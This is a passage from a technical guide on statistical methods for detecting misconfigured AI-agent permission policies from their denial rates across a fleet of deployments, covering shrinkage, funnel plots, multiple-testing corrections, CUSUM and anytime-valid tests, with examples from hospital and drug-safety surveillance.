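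mean = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

variance = mean × (1 − mean) / (*a* + *b* + 1).

For the example fleet, suppose the distribution is Beta(2, 98). The mean is 2 / 100, or 2%, and the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is about 1.4 percentage points. If a deployment has *x* denials in *n* attempts, the best estimate of its true rate is

(*x* + *a*) / (*n* + *a* + *b*).

| Deployment | Observed rate | Calculation | Estimated true rate |
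|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15% | (45 + 2) / (300 + 100) | 11.8% |
| B | 15% | (3 + 2) / (20 + 100) | 4.2% |
| C | 2.6% | (260 + 2) / (10,000 + 100) | 2.6% |

The effect is the same as giving every deployment 100 extra attempts with two denials. These extra attempts hardly change C's rate, but they outweigh B's 20 real ones. Statisticians call this movement towards the average "shrinkage". A and B no longer tie for first place. The model also gives a range for each deployment's true rate, which is probably between about 1.4% and 8.4% for B and between about 9% and 15% for A. B's range includes the fleet's average.

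The analyst has to estimate *a* and *b* from the fleet. *A Revisit to Point Estimation Through the Empirical Bayes Method* (Nguyen, Pal and Dang, 2026) proves that a single deployment's count is not enough. The beta distribution that best fits only A's 45 denials in 300 attempts has a mean of 15% and no spread, so the estimate for A remains 15%. This proof covers only a single count and doesn't apply to a fleet of 400, although the paper presents it as a reason to doubt the method.

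*Optimal shrinkage estimation of mean parameters in family of distributions* describes two standard ways to estimate the parameters. The method of moments subtracts the variation due to chance from the variation in the observed rates. It works as follows when every deployment has 300 attempts, the average rate is 2% and the standard deviation of the observed rates is 1.61 percentage points:

1. The variance of the observed rates is 1.61², or 2.59 squared percentage points.
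2. Chance alone would produce a variance of 2 × 98 / 300, or about 0.65.
3. The difference, 1.94, is the variance of the true rates.
4. Rearranging the variance formula gives *a* + *b* = (2 × 98 / 1.94) − 1, or about 100.
5. The mean is 2%, so *a* is 2 and *b* is 98.

The other method, maximum likelihood, copes better with deployments of different sizes. For given values of *a* and *b*, the probability of *x* denials in *n* attempts is

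C(*n*, *x*) × B(*x* + *a*, *n* − *x* + *b*) / B(*a*, *b*),

where C(*n*, *x*) is the number of ways to choose *x* attempts out of *n*, and B is a standard mathematical function, the beta function. A computer multiplies these probabilities over all the deployments and searches for the values of *a* and *b* that make the product largest.

Australian border inspections provide some evidence that shrinkage helps in practice. Lane, Arthur and colleagues (2017), in *When does poor governance presage biosecurity risk?*, studied about 48,300 inspections of imported fruit and similar goods from 3,655 suppliers, many of which had very few inspections. They used the beta-binomial model to estimate each supplier's failure rate in one year, then used those estimates to predict which consignments would contain regulated pests the next year. The shrunken rates predicted better than the raw ones, ranking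 a contaminated consignment above a clean one 90% to 94% of the time. Much of that accuracy, however, came from differences between types of produce rather than between suppliers.

Shrinkage has a drawback for anyone looking for outliers. *Accounting for total variation and robustness in profiling health care providers* (Xia, He and colleagues, 2019) points out that it improves average accuracy by making estimates slightly better for the many ordinary providers and much worse for the few extreme ones. If A's true rate is 15%, the shrunken estimate of 11.8% is worse than the raw one. A deployment with 20 denials in 20 attempts would have an estimated true rate of 22 / 120, or 18%, although its policy almost certainly blocks everything.

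This happens because the fitted beta distribution makes a rate near 100% practically impossible. Ash and colleagues suggest considering more flexible distributions, including mixtures, which could allow for a small group of broken deployments. A simpler precaution is to show the raw counts next to the shrunken rate. If new deployments are both small and more often misconfigured, it may also help to shrink their rates towards the average for new deployments. That changes only the estimate of a deployment's rate, and the analyst can still compare it with the whole fleet.

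### Scoring every action in every deployment

A fleet of 400 deployments with 50 actions each has 20,000 denial rates to check, most of them based on few denials. Drug regulators have a similar problem on a larger scale when they search patient reports for pairs of a drug and a side effect that occur together unusually often. The method William DuMouchel proposed in *Bayesian data mining in large frequency tables* (1999) calculates an expected count for each of millions of pairs, most of which have no reports or only one, then ranks the pairs by a shrunken ratio of observed to expected reports.

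The US Food and Drug Administration, or FDA, uses a version of this method routinely. The shrinkage can be extreme. A pair with one report may have a raw ratio of 10,000 and a final score close to 1. In the method's simplest form, which uses one gamma distribution for the true ratios, the shrunken ratio for a deployment is

(observed denials + *a*) / (expected denials + *a*).

If the expected denials are adjusted for the mix of requests, the formula accounts for both mix and chance. With *a* = 2, and assuming A, B and C have the average mix, the ratios are 5.9 for A, 2.1 for B, 1.3 for C and exactly 1 for D. The FDA's score is a geometric mean, which gives slightly lower values.

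Drug regulators also use a simpler measure, the proportional reporting ratio. To apply it to denials, the analyst divides an action's share of denials in one deployment by its share in the others. If pushes make up 45 of A's 60 denials, or 75%, and 20% of denials elsewhere, the ratio is 3.75. Regulators rely on such shares because they don't know how many people took each drug, a limitation that *Comprehensive Analysis of Gastrointestinal Injury Induced by Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* also acknowledges.

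The measure could be useful for an old log that recorded only denials. However, it would miss a misconfigured policy that denied every action ten times too often, because each action's share of the denials would stay the same and the ratio would be 1. Dividing denials by attempt counts avoids this problem.

### Misconfigured deployments inside the baseline

The fleet that provides the baseline will usually include some misconfigured deployments, which make one another look less unusual. Suppose a fault raises the denial rate to 20% in 20 of the 400 deployments, while the other 380 still average 2%. The fleet's average rises only to 2.9%, but the standard deviation of the true rates rises from 1.4 to about 4.2 percentage points. A rate of 15% is then only about three standard deviations above the average, down from more than nine.

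Using the median instead of the average solves part of the problem, because 20 extreme values barely move the median of 400. But the median works badly for small deployments. With 20 attempts each and a true denial rate of 2%, two-thirds of deployments have no denials, so the median rate is zero. The analyst can calculate the median from the larger deployments only.

The spread needs a robust estimate as well. Xia and colleagues developed one for data on more than 6,000 US dialysis centres, where an ordinary estimate can be too large if many centres have extreme results. They score each centre by how far its result is from the expected one, in units of the variation due to chance, and then fit a normal curve to the central part of these scores. The fit depends on how many centres fall outside that part, but not on how extreme they are. Because larger centres have more widely spread scores,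 they let the curve vary with centre size.

It also helps to leave the deployment under test out of its own baseline, especially if it is large. Suppose one deployment makes half of a fleet's attempts and has a denial rate of 10%, while the rest have a rate of 2%. The pooled rate is 6%, so the large deployment's rate is less than twice the baseline, even though it is five times the rate of its peers. The proportional reporting ratio leaves the drug under test out of its baseline, but the FDA's shrunken score keeps it in.

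Leaving one deployment out of the baseline doesn't help if several share a fault. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis*, studied reports of bone death linked to medicines. A few groups of drugs had so many reports that they inflated the expected count for all the others. The researchers checked 34 drugs with no plausible link to the disease, and every one had a ratio below 1, as if it protected patients. Removing the dominant drugs' reports rescaled the other estimates by a factor of about 2.35. An analyst can look for the same sign in a fleet. A baseline well above most deployments' rates probably includes a few very high ones.

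Past faults can contaminate a baseline in the same way. *Adapting the Flexible Farrington Algorithm for daily situational awareness and alert system* describes how the UK Health Security Agency looks for disease outbreaks by comparing each week with the previous five years. To keep old outbreaks from hiding new ones, the algorithm gives unusual weeks less weight. A week whose standardized deviation from the fitted count is 5 receives one twenty-fifth of the normal weight.

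### Faults that every deployment shares

None of these corrections helps when one fault affects the whole fleet. If an update to the built-in rules raises every deployment's denial rate from 2% to 6%, the median triples too, and every ratio of observed to expected denials stays at about 1. A fault in slightly more than half of the deployments is more misleading. If most administrators copied a template that omits `"$defaults"` from the block list, the median would reflect the weakened policy, and the correctly configured deployments would look too strict.

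Comparing each deployment with its own past can reveal some faults that deployments share. Microsoft takes this approach in Entra ID Protection, which learns each agent's normal activity and looks for departures from it. Comparing a deployment with its own past misses different faults than comparing it with other deployments.

| Fault | Comparison with peers | Comparison with its own past |
|---|---|---|
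| One deployment has had it since installation | Can find it | Misses it |
| One deployment developed it last week | Can find it | Can find it |
| An update introduced it everywhere last week | Misses it | Can find it |
| Every deployment has had it since installation | Misses it | Misses it |

To find a fault of the last kind, someone has to compare the policy's decisions with what its owners intended.

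### Keeping the baseline current

AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends collecting two to four weeks of data for a first baseline, then updating it with a rolling window, which drops old data as new data arrives. Without updates, normal behaviour moves away from the baseline, and AWS warns that the monitor will eventually flag every day as anomalous. AWS suggests weekly windows for agents that developers are still changing, and monthly or longer ones for stable agents.

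A rolling window can also hide a fault by including it in the baseline. If a deployment's rate rises from 2% to 6% and stays there, a weekly baseline made only from its own data will reach 6% after seven days, and the rate will no longer look unusual. A baseline shared by 400 deployments is much less vulnerable, because one such change moves the fleet's average by only 0.01 percentage points. A slow drift across the whole fleet can still shift the shared baseline, so an older one, perhaps from six months earlier, is a useful second reference. When the vendor releases new built-in rules, the analyst should start a new window instead of averaging over two policies.

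A denial rate can depend heavily on when someone measures it. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 20 AI agents that help run Microsoft's cloud network. Most denials came from checks on the details of a request, such as a rule against naming a production environment, rather than from bans on whole tools. The agents' denial rate fell over eight months, so a baseline frozen in the first month would have been too high by the eighth. A new fault that returned one agent to the old rate would then have looked normal.

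Malik and colleagues attribute the fall in the denial rate to the agents learning their limits, but fewer faulty rules could also have lowered it. In the fourth month, the company let the teams that own each tool write the rules for it. The median time to change a policy dropped from 5.3 days to 0.8, and conflicts between policies fell from 8.2 to 1.4 a month. Their report doesn't separate these two explanations from each other or from a change in the mix of requests.

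The fleet would also be hard to monitor by comparing its agents. They have different jobs, so few are natural peers. Together they perform about 450 operations a day, or roughly 22 each, and the policy wrongly blocks 0.3% of legitimate operations. An average agent would therefore perform about 160 operations a week, with at most one wrongful denial in most weeks and only about two in a month.

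## Setting the alarm threshold

An alarm threshold is the point at which a deployment's denial rate is unusual enough for someone to look into it. The simplest choice is one fixed rate for the whole fleet, such as 5%, but this works badly for both small and large deployments. In a deployment with 20 attempts, a single denial is already 5%. If the true rate is 2%, the chance of at least one denial is 33%, so about a third of such deployments would raise an alarm each period with nothing wrong. A deployment with 10,000 attempts could go from 2% to 4.9%, which is 290 extra denials, without raising an alarm.

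A threshold set at a multiple of the baseline, such as three times the expected rate, adapts to each action but doesn't account for the number of attempts. With a 2% baseline, two denials in 20 attempts exceed the threshold, yet two or more denials happen by chance 6% of the time. The rule also can't work for actions that policies often deny. If the baseline is 40%, the threshold is 120%, and a denial rate can't exceed 100%.

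### Limits that narrow as attempts grow

A funnel plot solves this by making the threshold depend on the number of attempts. It plots each deployment's denial rate against its number of attempts. A horizontal line marks the baseline, and the curved limits above and below it narrow into a funnel as attempts increase. The statistician David Spiegelhalter set out the method for comparing hospitals in 2005. *Methods for Comparing Clinical Outcomes across Institutions*, from the UK's national assessment of university research (REF), describes how British health regulators came to use it.

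The width of the funnel comes from the binomial model, which assumes that every attempt has the same independent chance *p* of a denial. With *n* attempts, the standard deviation of the observed rate is

√(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*).

At a baseline of 2%, the standard deviation of the observed rate is 3.1 percentage points for 20 attempts, 0.8 for 300 and 0.14 for 10,000. Analysts usually draw limits at about two and three standard deviations from the baseline. *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* (Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues, 2023) describes how British hospital audits use the two levels. Crossing the inner limit is an "alert", which the auditors raise with the hospital, and crossing the outer limit is an "alarm", which may start a review.

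All four deployments in the example fleet are outside the outer limit. A is 16 standard deviations above the baseline, D is 4.9, C is 4.3 and B is 4.2. B's result is misleading, because a distance in standard deviations has its usual meaning only when the counts are large enough to follow a normal curve. B's expected count is 0.4 denials. The exact probability of three or more is one minus the probabilities of none, one and two:

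100% − 66.8% − 27.2% − 5.3% = 0.7%.

The normal curve would give about 1.6 in 100,000, which is more than 400 times too small. *The probability of being identified as an outlier* (Seaton and Manktelow, 2012) found that the actual false-alarm probabilities of hospital funnel plots can also be far from the stated ones. An analyst also can't choose a count that gives exactly the desired probability. For B, three denials have a probability of 0.7% and four have 0.06%, with nothing in between. *Specifying the Probability Characteristics of Funnel Plot Control Limits* (Manktelow and Seaton, 2012) compares ways to interpolate between such counts when drawing the curves. For an automatic alarm, it is simpler to calculate each deployment's exact probability and compare it with the chosen level.

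C's count is large enough for the normal curve. If C's true rate were 2%, it would have 260 or more denials in only about 2 of every 100,000 periods, so we can be confident that its true rate is higher. But many deployments whose policies work as intended also have true rates above 2%, so this result doesn't show that C's policy is misconfigured.

### Allowing for excess spread

Pavlou and colleagues warn that limits based on chance alone flag too many hospitals, because hospitals differ for reasons that no adjustment fully captures. The beta-binomial model from the shared baseline includes this excess spread. In that model, the variance of a deployment's observed rate is

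(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1) / (*a* + *b* + 1)).

With *a* = 2 and *b* = 98, the last factor is about 1.2 for B, 4 for A and D, and 100 for C. C's standard deviation therefore rises tenfold, from 0.14 to 1.4 percentage points, and its distance from the baseline falls from 4.3 standard deviations to 0.4.

| Deployment | Distance, chance only | Probability of at least this many denials, chance only | Distance, with excess spread | Probability, with excess spread |
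|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16.1 | Practically zero | 8.1 | 1.5 in 100,000 |
| B | 4.2 | 0.7% | 3.8 | 1.5% |
| C | 4.3 | 2 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 27% |
| D | 4.9 | 4 in 100,000 | 2.5 | 2.9% |

These figures compare every deployment with a 2% rate, although D's mix of requests already explains its rate. About one working deployment in four would have a rate at least as high as C's, so C is ordinary. B's probability doubles but is still small enough to look interesting on its own, and only A is still extreme.

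A's probability also has to come from the exact model. A normal curve would put the chance of a result 8.1 standard deviations above the mean at less than one in a quadrillion, but the exact model puts it at 1.5 in 100,000 because the beta distribution has a long upper tail. That tail is an assumption, and a fleet contains few deployments to check it against, so an analyst shouldn't treat such a small probability as precise.

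The next table shows the lowest denial rate that would raise an alarm at a false-alarm probability of 0.1%.

| Attempts | Chance only | With excess spread |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 25% |
| 300 | 5.3% | 10.3% |
| 10,000 | 2.5% | 9% |

With excess spread, the funnel's limits become nearly parallel for large deployments, as REF notes. An older correction instead multiplies every hospital's binomial variance by the same factor. In the data on heart surgery at 41 hospitals that Pavlou and colleagues used, the factor was 4.39, which makes the limits about 2.1 times as wide. Several hospitals were outside the limits before the correction, but only two were afterwards, one with high mortality and one with low.

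The choice between the two corrections matters most for large deployments. In the example fleet, the factor would be about 4 for deployments with 300 attempts. If the analyst applied the same factor to C, its distance would be 2.1 standard deviations instead of 0.4. Pavlou and colleagues compared three methods that allow for excess spread. Three of the 41 hospitals were flagged by at least one method, but only one was flagged by all three. For another heart procedure, performed at 88 hospitals, seven were flagged by at least one method and two by all three.

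Wide limits also miss real differences. Termorshuizen, Brinkman and colleagues (2026), in *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as ‘in control’*, studied 759,498 admissions to 88 Dutch intensive care units over eleven years. A unit's mortality was above the widest limit in only four of 877 yearly results. Among results inside the wide limits, the odds of death for two similar patients at two randomly chosen units typically differed by about 20%. Some units had high mortality year after year without ever crossing the limit. In the example fleet, the denial rate of a deployment with 10,000 attempts could rise from 2% to 8%, adding 600 denials, and remain inside the funnel. Comparing the deployment with its own past would reveal the change much sooner.

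### A minimum effect size

If the deployments in a peer group are very similar, there is little excess spread, and a large deployment can again trigger an alarm over a trivial difference. Requiring a minimum effect size prevents this. For example, the monitor could raise an alarm only if a deployment has at least twice the expected number of denials and at least ten more than expected.

A passes both tests, with 45 denials against 6 expected. B has more than seven times the expected number but only 2.6 extra denials. C has 60 extra denials but only 1.3 times the expected number. The ratio doesn't measure harm, since C has a lower ratio than A but more extra denials (60 against 39). Whether C's extra denials deserve attention depends on how much work it takes to investigate an alarm.

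A stricter method is to test whether a deployment's true rate is above the highest rate the analyst would tolerate, instead of above the baseline. If the analyst would tolerate up to 4%, a deployment with 18 denials in 300 attempts would not raise an alarm, because its observed rate of 6% is only 1.8 standard deviations above 4%.

Requiring a minimum number of expected events also helps. *National hospital mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018) describes a monitor at Imperial College London that covers English hospitals. Its operators don't notify a hospital if fewer than five deaths were expected. At a 2% denial rate, the same rule would require 250 attempts and exclude B.

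### Thousands of comparisons

If the monitor covers 25 actions in each of 400 deployments, it makes 10,000 tests per round. A normal curve has 0.135% of its area more than three standard deviations above the average, so about 13 tests would raise an alarm by chance even if every policy worked. The real number could be much higher because the distribution of denials has a long upper tail. For a deployment with 300 attempts, the three-standard-deviation threshold is 21 denials when the standard deviation includes the excess spread. In the example fleet's model, 1.4% of working deployments reach that threshold, which would give about 136 alarms in 10,000 tests.

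The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable false-alarm probability by the number of tests. For a 5% chance of any false alarm in a round of 400 tests, the limit for each test is 0.05 / 400, or 12.5 in 100,000. A's probability of 1.5 in 100,000 is well below that, so A raises an alarm. With 10,000 tests, the limit is 0.5 in 100,000, and A no longer raises one.

One remedy is to run fewer tests by dropping every combination of deployment and action with fewer than five expected denials. If 3,000 combinations remained, the limit would be about 1.7 in 100,000, and A would pass again. This is legitimate only if the analyst chooses which combinations to drop by their number of attempts, not their observed denials. Dropping combinations because they had few denials would keep those whose counts were high by chance and make them look more significant than they are.

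Another remedy is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure:

1. Sort the *m* probabilities from smallest to largest.
2. Give the one in position *k* a limit of *k* × *q* / *m*, where *q* is the acceptable share of false alarms.
3. Find the last position where the probability is at or below its limit, and raise an alarm for that test and every one before it.

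With *q* = 10% and 10,000 tests, the limit is 1 in 100,000 for the smallest probability and 2 in 100,000 for the next. A misses the limit if its probability is the smallest, but meets it if one other test has a smaller probability. The limit loosens in this way because one doubtful alarm among several well-supported ones adds little to the overall share of false alarms. Pavlou and colleagues recommend this approach for comparing several hundred surgeons, because Bonferroni would miss too many real outliers. The guarantee is an average over many rounds, so most of the alarms in any one round can still be false.

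Pooling each deployment's actions would reduce the tests to 400, but it could hide the fault. Suppose A attempts each of its 25 actions 300 times, and only pushes have an unusual denial rate. Its overall denial rate is then about 2.5%, similar to C's. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, found the same effect when monitoring quality scores that one AI model gave to another's answers. When quality fell in a single topic, separate monitors for each topic detected the fall, but a monitor that combined all topics never did at any of three sampling rates.

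The Imperial College monitor shows that a strict limit can make thousands of parallel tests manageable. According to *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, it covers about 135 hospital organisations and 122 groups of diagnoses and procedures, or roughly 16,500 combinations. The limit allows each combination a 0.1% chance of a false alarm per year, or about 16 false alarms a year overall. Cecil and colleagues report that the monitor generated 860 alerts in nine and a half years, or about 90 a year. If the limit works as designed, chance accounts for fewer than a fifth of these alerts.

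### Checking the same deployment repeatedly

A monitor usually runs every day or week, and each run can raise a false alarm. With independent weekly tests at the 5% level, a stable deployment has a 92% chance of at least one false alarm within 50 weeks. Li tested the common practice of repeating a test on a rolling window at the 5% level whenever a new result arrives. This practice raised a false alarm in 75% of the simulated streams in which nothing changed, and in 67% on a second dataset.

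Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that companies should monitor a model's refusals and other behaviour with methods designed for repeated checks. The oldest of these in common use is the CUSUM, or cumulative sum, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954. It keeps a running score that rises with each denial and falls with each allowed attempt, but never goes below zero. To detect a rise in the denial rate from 2% to 6%, the changes in the score are

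denial: ln(0.06 / 0.02) = +1.10

allowed attempt: ln(0.94 / 0.98) = −0.042.

A denial raises the score because it is three times as likely at a 6% denial rate as at 2%. An allowed attempt lowers the score slightly, and about 26 of them cancel one denial. At a steady rate of 2%, the score falls by 0.019 per attempt on average, so it stays near zero. At 6%, it rises by an average of 0.027 per attempt until it crosses a limit and triggers an alarm. After A's 45 denials and 255 allowed attempts, the score would be at least 38.8.

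A higher limit gives fewer false alarms but slower detection. The trade-off is favourable, because raising the limit by 0.7 roughly doubles the average time between false alarms and adds only about 26 attempts to the time to detect a 6% rate. No simple formula gives the exact limit, so Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020), in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, find it by simulation. They generate 100,000 sequences with the normal failure rate, record the highest score in each, and choose the limit that only the desired share of sequences exceeds. The limit applies only to sequences of that length, because the chance of a false alarm grows with length and eventually approaches 100%.

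Many designers instead choose the limit to give a desired average time before a false alarm. Hubig and colleagues consider this average hard to interpret because the times vary widely. If the average is 10,000 attempts, about half of the false alarms occur within the first 7,000, and nearly 10% occur within the first 1,000.

A CUSUM with the fleet's baseline would also produce false alarms because of excess spread. The score tends to rise whenever a deployment's true rate is above about 3.7%. In the example fleet, 12% of working deployments are above that rate, so about 48 of the 400 would eventually raise an alarm, and again after every reset. The starting rate should therefore be each deployment's own normal rate, shrunk towards the baseline if it has few attempts. The monitor must also merge retries before it updates the score, because three denials of the same push would add 3.3 within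 seconds.

### Tests that remain valid at every look

An anytime-valid test limits the chance of a false alarm however often someone checks the results. It can work like a series of fair bets. The monitor starts with one unit of money, multiplies it by 3 after every denial and by 0.959 after every allowed attempt. These are the same likelihood ratios that the CUSUM uses, before taking logarithms. If the true rate is 2%, the expected multiplier is

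0.02 × 3 + 0.98 × 0.959 = 1,

so the bets make no profit on average. A result called Ville's inequality says that the chance of such a fair game ever reaching 1 / α is at most α. If the monitor raises an alarm at 1,000 units, the chance that it ever raises a false one is at most 0.1%.

Running 10,000 tests at once also delays detection only moderately. For a 5% chance of any false alarm, a single test must accumulate 20 units of money before it raises an alarm, and with a Bonferroni correction each of the 10,000 tests must accumulate 200,000. Because the money grows exponentially when the denial rate is 6%, the wait rises only from about 110 attempts to about 460.

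In Li's experiments, an anytime-valid test had a false-alarm rate of 3%, below the 10% limit. It detected a subtle change in the judging model in 97% of runs on one dataset and 83% on the other. A carefully calibrated version of Page's method also stayed within the limit but detected the same change in only 8% and 40% of runs, respectively. The experiments used quality scores rather than denials, so the differences between the two methods may be larger or smaller for denials.

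The guarantee can make detection slow. *Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, a tutorial for the Python library glide, simulates 50 weekly checks of a chatbot's error rate, with an alarm limit of 30%. In a stream with a constant rate of 28%, separate weekly tests raised four false alarms and the anytime-valid monitor raised none. In a second stream, the rate started to climb after week 15 and passed 30% in week 18. The weekly tests first raised an alarm in week 10, before the rate had started to climb, and the anytime-valid monitor did not raise one until week 38. That monitor was set to allow a 30% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter setting would have been slower still.

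Part of the delay comes from a long history of normal behaviour. After 1,000 attempts at a 2% rate, the money in the betting test has typically shrunk by a factor of more than 100 million. If the rate then rises to 6%, the test needs nearly 1,000 more attempts to reach 1,000 units, compared with about 260 if it had started fresh. The CUSUM avoids this delay because its score cannot fall below zero, but it does not limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

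A designer therefore has to check which guarantee a method offers. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026), on monitoring credit models, guarantees an average of at least 20 months before a false alarm at the 5% level. That may be acceptable for one model, but it could mean 20 false alarms a month in a fleet of 400.

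Both kinds of guarantee assume that the normal rate is known. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a version that sets its limit from calibration data. This version detects more, but its guarantee holds only for most calibration samples. A change of model can also invalidate the normal rate because, as *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) points out, a threshold calibrated for one model can't be assumed to work for its replacement. The analyst should restart the test after such a change and whenever the baseline starts a new window.

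A staged release offers a better comparison than the old baseline. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) describes how software companies randomly assign users to the current or the new version and compare error counts as they arrive. If a company did this with a new policy, the two groups would have similar users and requests, so excess spread between deployments would matter much less.

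### How many attempts detection needs

The usual formula for the number of attempts needed to detect a rise from *p*₀ to *p*₁ is

*n* = (*z*₁ × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + *z*₂ × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)))² / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)².

Here *z*₁ is 3.09 for a one-sided false-alarm probability of 0.1%, and *z*₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, which means detecting the rise four times out of five. For a rise from 2% to 6%, this gives

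(3.09 × 0.14 + 0.84 × 0.237)² / 0.04² ≈ 250 attempts.

The formula uses a normal approximation and somewhat underestimates the number of attempts needed. With 250 attempts, the exact binomial limit is 14 denials, and a deployment with a true rate of 6% reaches it only 64% of the time. An exact calculation gives about 320 attempts, which would take B 16 weeks at 20 attempts a week.

These numbers apply when the normal rate is known, as when a deployment is compared with its own stable past. When it is compared with peers instead, excess spread in their rates can make detection impossible. In the example fleet, the alarm limit for a very large deployment is about 9%, so a steady rate of 6% would not trigger an alarm no matter how many attempts were observed.

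Hospital monitoring has the same difficulty with small units. Hubig and colleagues simulated hospitals with 7, 42 and 105 patients a year for a given measure. Most of their charts had low power, and most of the charts for small hospitals failed to detect worse performance within a year. For one group of small, low-risk hospitals, the simulated limit was zero, so the chart would have raised an alarm at every patient.

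Waiting for data is only part of the delay. At Imperial College, the median time between a hospital crossing the threshold and being notified by letter was 15 weeks, according to Cecil and colleagues. A company with live logs can be much faster, but running the monitor weekly still adds a delay of up to seven days.

### Unusually low rates

A policy that blocks too little may produce no denials, but it takes many attempts before a lack of denials becomes suspicious. At a true denial rate of 2%, the chance of seeing no denials in *n* attempts is 0.98^*n*, which first falls below 0.1% at 342 attempts.

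Excess spread makes the wait much longer, because some working deployments have very low true rates. In the beta-binomial model, the chance of no denials is

(98 × 99) / ((*n* + 98) × (*n* + 99)).

The chance that a correctly configured deployment has no denials is still 6% after 300 attempts, so about 24 of 400 such deployments would have none. The chance falls below 0.1% only after about 3,000 attempts. A monitor with the same limit above and below the baseline would therefore find most overly strict policies long before it found an overly permissive one.

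Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a guide for engineers who run online services, recommends generating artificial traffic when a service has too few real requests. A company could test an AI policy in the same way by attempting a harmless action that the policy should deny, such as pushing dummy data to an outside repository that the company owns. If the policy allows the action, that one test reveals a misconfiguration that might not show up in thousands of ordinary actions. Each test checks only the rule that should block it, and its results must not count toward the deployment's denial rate.

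### Two published rules

Envoy is a program that distributes requests among a group of servers and temporarily stops using those that fail too often. Envoy's *Outlier detection (proto)* lists its default settings. Every ten seconds, Envoy compares the success rates of servers that received at least 100 requests, provided there are at least five of them. It removes any server whose rate is more than 1.9 standard deviations below the average. It also removes a server after five consecutive errors. A server's first removal lasts 30 seconds, and repeat removals last longer. Envoy normally removes no more than 10% of the group at a time.

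Envoy calculates the standard deviation from the servers' own rates, so its limit automatically includes excess spread. But a limit of 1.9 standard deviations would be far too low for a fleet in which people investigate each alarm, because about 11 of 400 working deployments would exceed it every round if rates were normally distributed. That many false alarms is tolerable in Envoy because a mistaken removal does little harm and ends automatically.

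The rule also stops working when many servers fail together. If a share *f* of them have the same fault and the rest are identical, each faulty server is √((1 − *f*) / *f*) standard deviations from the average. Once *f* exceeds about 22%, this distance is less than 1.9, and the rule removes none of them. With a threshold of three standard deviations, the limit is 10%, so 41 equally faulty deployments in a fleet of 400 would all go undetected. Envoy has a separate rule, off by default, for servers that fail at least 85% of requests, regardless of the average.

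Google's rule compares a service with a target rather than with its peers. The target, called a service level objective (SLO), might be 99.9% successful requests over 30 days, and the remaining 0.1% is the error budget. The burn rate is the actual error rate divided by the budgeted rate, so at a burn rate of 1 the budget lasts exactly 30 days. Google recommends four combinations of threshold and time windows, each of which raises an alert only if the burn rate exceeds the threshold over both a long and a short window. The table also shows the equivalent denial rates for a budget of 2%.

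| Long window | Short window | Burn rate | Equivalent denial rate | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5 minutes | 14.4 | 28.8% | Page an engineer |
| 6 hours | 30 minutes | 6 | 12% | Page an engineer |
| 24 hours | 2 hours | 3 | 6% | Open a ticket |
| 3 days | 6 hours | 1 | 2% | Open a ticket |

The multiples come from the share of the budget that Google considers significant. For example, using 2% of a 30-day budget in one hour is 0.02 × 720, or 14.4 times the sustainable rate. The long window shows that the problem is large enough to matter, and the short one stops the alert soon after someone fixes it. Severe faults raise an alarm quickly, while mild ones take up to three days. If A's 15% rate were steady, the six-hour rule would page an engineer.

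The budget should be a rate that the owner would tolerate, which is usually higher than the baseline. With a 2% budget, about 41% of the example fleet's working deployments have a true rate high enough to keep the three-day rule active, compared with about 4% with a 5% budget. But a high budget can disable the fastest rule. Google gives the example of a service with a 90% target, for which even a total outage would never trigger the one-hour alert. For denials, this happens with any budget of 7% or more, because triggering the rule would take a denial rate above 100% (14.4 times 7%).

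Burn rates also don't account for the number of attempts. In a deployment with ten pushes an hour, three denials in one session give an hourly rate of 30% and could page an engineer. Google suggests combining small services that are likely to fail together, such as those that share a database. Deployments that load the same policy file could form such a group. Google also advises against tuning the windows and burn rates separately for each service, because hundreds of custom settings would be unmanageable. Instead, it sorts requests into a few classes by importance and gives each class its own target. An analyst could group the 25 actions the same way, with, for example, one budget for reading files and another for pushing code.

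## What false alarms cost, and how many to accept

When faults are rare, most alarms are false, even with a strict threshold. Suppose a monitor makes 10,000 comparisons, each covering one action in one deployment, and five of them involve a real misconfiguration. The test catches 80% of the faults and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other comparisons. It raises four true alarms and about ten false ones, so about 29% of its alarms are true.

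This is an application of Bayes' theorem:

chance that an alarm is true = (base rate × detection rate) / (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate).

The base rate, the share of comparisons with a fault, is 0.05% here. Comparisons without a fault outnumber those with one by about 2,000 to 1, so the false-alarm rate matters much more than the detection rate. Catching every fault would raise the chance that an alarm indicates a real fault to only 33%, but cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would raise it to 80%.

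*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied this argument to software that searches computer logs for attackers. In its example, a small site produces a million log records a day, and two intrusions affect ten records each. If a detector caught every intrusion and had a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, a third of its alarms would still be false. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 98% would be false.

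A misconfiguration usually lasts until somebody fixes it, so an analyst can wait for a second alarm before acting. An intrusion may be over in minutes, but *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting times for intrusion alarms too, because acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless.

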